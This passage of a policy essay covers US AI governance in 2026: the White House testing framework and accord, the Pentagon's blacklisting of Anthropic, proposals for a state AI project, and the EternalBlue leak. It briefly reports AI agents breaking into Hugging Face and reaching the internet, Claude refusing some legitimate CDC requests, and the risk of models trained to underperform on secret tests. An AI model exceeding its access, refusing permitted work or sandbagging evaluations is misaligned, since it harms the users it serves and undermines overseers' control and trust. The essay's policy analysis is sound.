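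In a post quoted by SmarterX, Altman wrote that a required preview period for outside testing "is not a bad idea", but added: "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The distinction is sensible, because a delay for testing treats all customers alike and ends when the tests do, while a list of approved customers gives some companies an advantage over their competitors and lets officials grant or withhold access as a favour. When the executive order came out, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, had warned that its rules on partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration.

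But someone has to choose the customers in any limited release, and a company has its own interests. Officials may know better than OpenAI which power company or bank most needs protection, and Congress can question them about their choices. To do that usefully, Congress needs to know what criteria the officials applied, and they published none in June.

#### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the restrictions on the understanding that a regular process would replace them. The White House finished its framework for testing models by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

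On September 9 a coalition of 28 groups asked the president to release it. The groups ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but said that a government able to restrict public access to such important technology had a duty to disclose its standards and procedures. The groups also thought secrecy helped the largest companies, because smaller and open-source developers could not prepare for rules they had never seen.

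The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. That doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as who decides, how long it takes and how a company can challenge the decision. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the system as licensing in all but name. One open question was whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, so a ban on sharing could remove an independent check.

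#### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now wanted officials to use for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor would also examine the controls, and an independent committee of the board would oversee both the team and the auditor. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

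The accord specifically mentions stopping models from hacking or gaining access they should not have, a danger the June order did not address. A licence for foreign users could not have stopped OpenAI's own agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July, but controls on training and testing might have. The accord's promises are voluntary, however, and the text says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time".

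On October 4 Trump set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. They have 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

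## The state as user: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government limited who could use Anthropic's models. It had already spent months fighting the company over limits on its own use of them. If a state obtains a powerful AI system, somebody has to decide which uses are off limits. Anthropic tried to set those limits in its contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and the department responded by blacklisting the company.

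American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

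### The two refusals

In autumn 2025 the department was planning to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left little room for exceptions.

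Anthropic insisted on restricting two uses. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Lin's order calls them mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

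These exceptions left the military a great deal of freedom. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the uses Anthropic allowed. Amodei also supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but said today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help the department improve these weapons. A more reliable model could therefore remove much of his objection to them, but not his objection to mass surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

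Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials took the executive's question as a sign that the company might interfere. One official told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price", according to Scientific American.

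On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, pointing out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

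More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred any company that works with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The talks continued anyway. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led them, wrote a memo on March 2 calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, but two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

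| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | February 27 | Lin ruled that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | February 27 | The government conceded that no statute authorised it, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Supply-chain designation under a 2010 law | March 3 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
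| Supply-chain designation under a 2018 law | March 3 | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing |
| Forced supply under the Defense Production Act | Threatened on February 24 | Hegseth did not carry out the threat |

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon can stop buying from a company, and Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Supply-chain laws go further by letting officials exclude a company from subcontracts as well as its own contracts, without the usual hearing beforehand. Congress wrote these laws to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems.

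The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic sued in California on March 9, and Lin suspended the measures on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She saw no sign of sabotage in Anthropic's open insistence on certain contract terms.

The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and a week later Michael had dropped the claim. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned", although the department tests each new version before using it. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated its right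 to free speech. Lin also concluded that they should have let Anthropic respond before they acted.

The 2018 law is broader, applying to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the judges declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

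On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation for a 2–1 majority of the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it not to do certain tasks, and that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. RedState quotes him as accepting that the company had "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes. The National Law Review adds that even a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying might qualify for designation.

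The two rulings rest partly on different facts about where Claude's limits are. Lin found that the two disputed limits on Claude Gov existed only in the contract, since Anthropic cannot technically enforce them or see what the department asks the model. Katsas relied on the model's training. Both descriptions can be true, because a model may refuse a task that the contract allows. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, a public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But such refusals are separate from the two clauses that started the dispute.

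The judges also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. The evidence is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum depended only on the contract clause, and the department kept negotiating after Amodei published criticism. But Michael's memo gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating it as a greater risk.

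Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit panel to rule.

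### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other work. Officials used it to obtain medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. How far the act applies to an AI model depends on what the government orders.

An order for the existing Claude Gov on its existing terms would be fairly ordinary, and would require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon ahead of other customers. But Hegseth wanted the model without the two contractual limits. The government could argue that a power to secure defence supplies is of little use if the supplier can still forbid lawful defence uses. Anthropic could reply that the act lets the government buy ahead of other customers but not change the terms of sale. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order from a buyer who won't meet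 its regular terms, though it is debatable whether that covers rules on use as well as matters such as price and payment.

An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend. It would require Anthropic's engineers to make a product the company does not sell. Anthropic could also argue that deciding what a model will and won't say is a form of expression, which the Constitution protects from compulsion. The government would probably answer that it was buying a tool for its own use, not forcing Anthropic to say anything to the public. Because Hegseth never used the act, neither court had to decide these questions.

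The threat is not quite as contradictory as Amodei suggested. A government can depend on a system and distrust its maker, and that may be exactly when it wants the power to compel that maker. But it is harder to explain why officials who feared that Anthropic would poison its models would want to force the company to build them another.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, one of its own agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), had begun to deploy Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model, according to news reports from around mid-April that Lin cites. NASA was doing the same, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

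Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's order by then, so NASA could use the model. But the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, where the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. The department had given itself 180 days from March 5 to remove Anthropic's products, so existing uses could continue until the start of September. A new deployment is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's finding that the danger was urgent. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

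One possible explanation is that an agency might reasonably accept a model for finding software flaws that it would not trust in a targeting system. But the D.C. Circuit had accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude. If the NSA got an exception for Mythos, somebody in the government was already distinguishing between uses.

In September the department said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". It had also removed them from Maven Smart System, a military data platform built by the contractor Palantir. Some officials apparently still wanted Mythos. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in the model as a sign of the harm the ban could do.

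### Who should decide

#### The government's case

Americans can vote out a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the military, but voters have no comparable control over Amodei. A company that builds fighter aircraft does not choose their missions, and Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic is allowed to impose two limits that many people like, another supplier could impose limits that they find appalling, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally. A supplier's new owners could also change its terms.

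The practical argument is that commanders need to know in advance what a system will do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer facing a missile attack might see it as a delay. Lawfare reports that the government also feared Anthropic had built undisclosed restrictions into its products. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's employer, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined Katsas's opinion,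 called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May.

#### Anthropic's case

Anthropic agrees that the military makes military decisions. Its main argument is that "lawful" is too weak a limit, because Congress and the courts set the present rules before powerful AI systems existed. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals fairly little, and combining them for a whole population would once have taken a huge staff. A powerful model could automatically assemble them into a profile of almost anyone, without any change in the law.

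The company also knows how its models fail. Amodei told the department in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of Claude's behaviour and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. An aircraft maker would likewise warn a customer not to fly above a certain height. A contract term is also not much of a veto when the customer can switch suppliers and the current supplier has offered to help it do so.

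#### Where the two sides really differ

WFMD quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right about the law, a ban on such surveillance would not have stopped the department from doing anything legal. But Amodei's example of purchased records shows that some mass surveillance could be legal. Under an "all lawful uses" standard, the department's own lawyers decide, at least at first, whether a new programme is legal, and in intelligence work they may do so in secret.

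Anthropic's limits have a serious weakness, because the company cannot see how the department uses Claude. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used it in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He added that such use would not have violated either of Anthropic's limits. A contractual ban can give an official grounds to object and a whistleblower something to report, but Anthropic would depend on them to learn of a breach.

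The government has the better argument about who should set permanent limits, though Anthropic is more convincing that the present ones are inadequate. Congress could settle much of this, for instance by requiring a warrant before agencies buy or combine such records and by specifying what human control of a weapon means. Such rules would still need inspectors with access to classified systems, but they would not depend on one company's contract. Leaving these decisions entirely to the executive is riskier because leaders might use AI to seize power, a danger that a later section covers.

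### When other suppliers say yes

As Hegseth told Amodei, he had many other suppliers. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and then added OpenAI's ChatGPT. In January Hegseth announced that the military would also use Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI had a deal without the constraints Anthropic had sought. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a message to his staff. After the message leaked, he apologised for it in a statement from Anthropic.

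Hegseth's January instruction requires the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so a new supplier has to accept the terms Anthropic refused. The refusal therefore did not stop the military from getting AI for either purpose. At most, it kept the military from using Claude for those purposes. About seven months later, the department reported that it had replaced Anthropic's products.

A company's refusal can still matter while its models are ahead of its competitors'. The Pentagon kept negotiating after announcing the blacklisting, and the NSA reportedly began using Mythos within days of its launch. Such a lead can be brief, as GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks. When several companies' models can do the work equally well, one company's refusal probably causes the government little more than the trouble of switching.

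Several companies refusing together would be much harder to ignore. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but in a personal capacity and without their employers. Companies that want to refuse also have to consider the risk to their business. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the blacklisting, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction prevented much of that, and the D.C. Circuit majority noted that investors reportedly valued Anthropic at over $900 billion. A smaller supplier without a rapidly growing civilian business might not survive long enough to win in court.

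The 17 former officials warned that companies would stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them over any safeguard it disliked. If they are right, the government will find it easier to buy AI for any lawful purpose, but fewer suppliers will be willing to tell it what their models cannot safely do.

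## State ownership: proposals for a single government AI project

The Pentagon could not get Claude without Anthropic's conditions because Anthropic owned the model and was free to refuse. A government that owned the most capable AI systems would not have to negotiate over their use. But proposals for state ownership are older than that dispute, and most of their supporters have other reasons. They doubt that private companies can protect a dangerous system from foreign spies, stop work on it when necessary or share what it earns.

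### Who has proposed what

#### Taking over the companies

The most direct proposal is for the government to take over existing AI companies. Ackerman (2026) argued for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs should not control it.

An American president probably could not take over AI companies alone. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). At Google, officials would have to separate the AI laboratory from a much larger company that uses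 the laboratory's models throughout its business.

A Senate bill introduced in September 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, explicitly raises nationalisation as an option. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would make developers of the largest models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also develop options for overseeing superintelligence (roughly, AI that can outdo people at most mental work and escape their control), "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

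That clause asks for proposals but does not authorise nationalisation, so a takeover would need another law. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's referral to a committee, on the day it was introduced, as the latest action. Such a law would more immediately affect custody of the weights, since the government could collect copies from every major developer and would then have to protect them.

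Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has talked about nationalisation more than any other business leader, but it is hard to tell whether he wants it. In June he predicted that full nationalisation would be the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). In September he told CNBC that AI companies might have to ask for it themselves. NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* quotes him describing what he took to be the companies' own thinking: "The view that I believe they have is, these businesses have to be nationalised". When the interviewer pressed him on whether the government should take over, he said he was unsure.

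Karp argued that a company that builds something capable of destroying a tenth of the world faces unlimited potential liability from lawsuits, which only a government could take on. A state takeover for this reason would be closer to a bailout than to a safety measure, because the public would acquire the liabilities along with the model, and the people who created the risk would no longer bear it.

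#### One central project

Under another proposal, the government would concentrate the most advanced work in a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, referring to the secret wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the commission described the programme as dedicated to "racing to" AGI.

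The best-known forecast of such a project also dates from 2024. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might remain private and work for the Pentagon under contract, as weapons makers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

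Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a president might try to set up such a project under the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The government could compel companies to accept contracts for the project and direct so much computing power to it that nobody else could train a comparable model. The companies would keep their shareholders and their names. She adds that lawyers disagree about whether the act permits this.

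#### Public shareholdings

Senator Bernie Sanders would leave AI companies in business but give the public half of each large one. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales. Sanders estimates that the shares would be worth nearly $7 trillion. A fund would hold them and pay out 5% a year, or about $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each American.

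The shares would also carry votes. According to AP, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders connects this to safety as well as money, saying in Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

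However, shareholders usually elect a company's directors and do not vote on individual products or training runs. With exactly half the votes, the commission could stop the other shareholders from electing directors it opposed, but it could not elect its own without some of their support. If it had to wait for an annual meeting, it might also be too late to stop a model already in training.

Some people who would never back Sanders support milder versions of his proposal. President Trump has called the idea of a government stake "very interesting", and OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The article gave Sanders's bill almost no chance of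 passing. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle to pass even ordinary safeguards, partly because Trump objects to anything that might hold the industry back.

#### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation requires no vote on ownership. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that it has already begun, through subsidies, government purchases, export controls, security vetoes and small shareholdings. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. India's government may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for the public computing power the company has received.

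By this definition, the orders and agreements of 2026 were steps towards state control. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the main point when it withheld Mythos, because it accepted that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. But a company can withhold a product without endorsing public ownership, just as a pharmaceutical company can accept that its drug needs a prescription without agreeing that the state should own the factory.

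### Why one project might be safer

The risk of theft is the argument that persuades most national-security specialists. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, or the higher levels, which are meant to stop states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights without government help.

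A single guarded site would have fewer copies of the system, fewer staff and fewer connections to the outside. Aschenbrenner would add strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for handling secrets, and military protection for the data centres. But none of these measures requires the government to own the company, and defence contractors already accept many of them. Ownership makes it easier to impose such rules on an unwilling developer, which is useful only if the government knows which rules to impose.

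Supporters also argue that a public danger should be under public authority. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon in existence, and he points out that private companies aren't allowed nuclear weapons as a check on the government's. He says armies already have a chain of command, courts and a tradition of refusing illegal orders, whereas the special boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves collapsed when first tested.

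The safety argument for a central project is that competing companies find it hard to pause development. If one company pauses, its customers and investors may go to another. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A central project could apply one set of limits to all the most advanced work in the country and stop all of it at once if a model crossed them. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which is difficult while several companies share that lead.

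That is the best reason for centralising, but whether it holds depends on who runs the project and what they want. The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project wanted it in order to race. Merging the American companies would end the race among them but not the race with China, which might then get more money. The president who controlled the project would also have to believe in the danger. In mid-September 2026, about two weeks before he signed the accord with AI companies, Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI as a hoax, according to 财联社's *AI安全风险引爆担忧？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

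### What a government project would lose

Dean Ball's first objection is that a secret military project might not be able to employ foreign nationals, who by his estimate make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading companies. The June export order briefly had that effect at Anthropic. The Manhattan Project relied on European refugees, so a government can make exceptions, but granting security clearances to thousands of people takes time.

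A single government project would also be hard to fund. Private investors pay for data centres because they hope to sell AI all over the world. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Ball wrote that nobody was building $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". If those investors left, taxpayers would have to contribute hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and many taxpayers already dislike privately funded data centres.

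Ball also thinks the benefits would spread more slowly. He thinks winning the competition in AI means getting it into ordinary businesses quickly, and a security agency has little reason to help with that. Aschenbrenner expects civilian uses to follow once the emergency is over, as the 707 airliner followed Boeing's work on military bombers. Hospitals and software maintainers could still go years without a system they could have used to protect themselves.

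Ball's most serious worry is about power. Richmond (2026), in *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*, reports his warning that a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes", and his complaint that about 15 people were improvising the government's policy. By then Ball was about to join OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* explains. OpenAI would lose a great deal in a government takeover, but Ball had argued against nationalisation in April, before he took the job. The next section covers how rulers might use such a system against their own citizens.

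Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, opposes both government shareholdings in AI companies and full takeovers. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline fares and routes in the United States. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s, concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that it should be abolished. Thierer expects AI companies to put as much effort into pleasing officials as the airlines did, and he fears that officials would influence what models say.

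Thierer's best evidence is that the Trump administration recently used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If officials will do that to save jobs at a steel plant, they could plausibly put pressure on an AI company in which they own 5%. Thierer is less convincing when he argues that central control would slow innovation. That would be a loss for most software, but people who want to centralise dangerous AI often want parts of its development to slow down.

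A government that owns an AI company also has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. To address this, Kalash would put public shares in a fund with few or no votes, separate from the departments that regulate and buy AI. That would protect the regulator's independence, but it would also remove the influence that Sanders wants. Such a passive shareholding can distribute the profits of a dangerous system without making it any safer.

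### Corporate, national and allied projects compared

Belfield compares AI projects run by private companies, by a single national government, and by a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies. The table ranks the three from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven properties.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people can accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
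| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: no release before thorough testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: does not encourage a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: does not provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgement from September 2024, offered as a contribution to a debate he does not expect to settle. If all seven properties counted equally, the national project would tie with private companies. It ranks higher than they do on legitimacy, security and safety, and lower on the other four. A reader will therefore prefer the state if they fear theft most, but the companies if they fear war or dictatorship more.

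The allied project does best on five of the seven. Several governments would have to agree on important decisions, which would make it harder for any one of them to misuse the system or rush it. Allies could also share the cost and supply things the United States lacks, such as chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and advanced chips from Taiwan. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with partners that paid different amounts for different degrees of access. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

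Belfield's partnership has probably become less feasible since he wrote about it. After the June export order, an ally would want firm guarantees of access before paying for an American data centre. The partnership would exclude China, so it differs considerably from ownership by an international body, the subject of a later section.

### Rules for a central project

Drawing partly on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends seven features to make a centralised US AI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development.

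- Technical teams would report dangerous abilities at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list.
- Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but only senior people could prolong the halt.
- A civilian board of technical experts would have legal power, granted by Congress, to forbid a training run or a new use of a model.
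- Internal auditors would check whether the safety measures worked, while a separate team estimated the chance of a catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a threatened attack.
- A separate research project would develop ways to verify an international agreement limiting AI.
- A plan for automated research would limit what AI systems could do on their own to speed up the work.

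The proposal is most detailed on the power to halt a run. A worried engineer would contact one designated person, who would stop the run. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the decision to the auditors and the risk team, and the board would have the final say on whether to restart. OpenAI responded slowly when an agent reached the internet in September, which suggests that such a rule would address a real weakness.

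The board would also have to approve each major step by more than a simple majority. It would vote before a training run began, after the run's main phase, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for systems far more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

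A government would probably not accept that. The closest model for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. But that board can only make recommendations. Congress would have to give the AI board much more power than it has ever given the nuclear one, over a project that presidents might consider more urgent. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, although Belfield's rankings suggest that it is one of the main weaknesses of a national project.

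### EternalBlue: a secret the state lost

Much of the case for a central project depends on a state being able to keep a dangerous system secure. The NSA is better equipped to do this than almost any other organisation, but it lost a much smaller secret, and the loss was very expensive.

Windows computers use a set of rules called SMB to share files and printers over a network. The NSA found a mistake in Microsoft's code for handling SMB messages and wrote a program, EternalBlue, to exploit it. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable computer by sending it specially constructed messages, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link.

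The NSA used the hacking tool EternalBlue for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited, according to a Washington Post investigation in May 2017. Former officials told the newspaper that the tool had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence, and one compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". They also said the agency had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that it should warn the company.

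In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA hacking tools and offer others for sale. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it understood what it had lost, and on March 14, 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaws used by one of the tools, EternalBlue. The group published EternalBlue online on April 14. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. The FBI had arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had taken home enormous quantities of secret files over about twenty years, but prosecutors never accused him of passing them on.

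#### WannaCry and NotPetya

On May 12, 2017, four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry began to encrypt files on computers around the world and demand about $300 in bitcoin to unlock them. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself, and within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, largely stopped the outbreak on the day it began by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. In England, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later estimated the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from $4 billion to $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

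NotPetya followed on June 27. The attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and it spread to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like another ransom program, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drugmaker Merck about $870 million. A White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion, and in February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. Besides using EternalBlue, NotPetya stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to enter others, including some that had Microsoft's fix.

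#### The process that should have weighed the risk

The American government used a procedure called the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to report such flaws or keep them for spying. Officials wrote it down in 2010, but the White House had to revive it in 2014 because agencies had not been applying it consistently. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage doesn't show how much danger remained, because a single flaw like EternalBlue can do more damage than hundreds of minor ones.

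The White House published the rules in November 2017, after that year's attacks. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board with members from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and foreign relations if the secret came out. It looks for consensus and votes if it cannot reach one. At least once a year, it reviews every flaw it has decided to keep secret.

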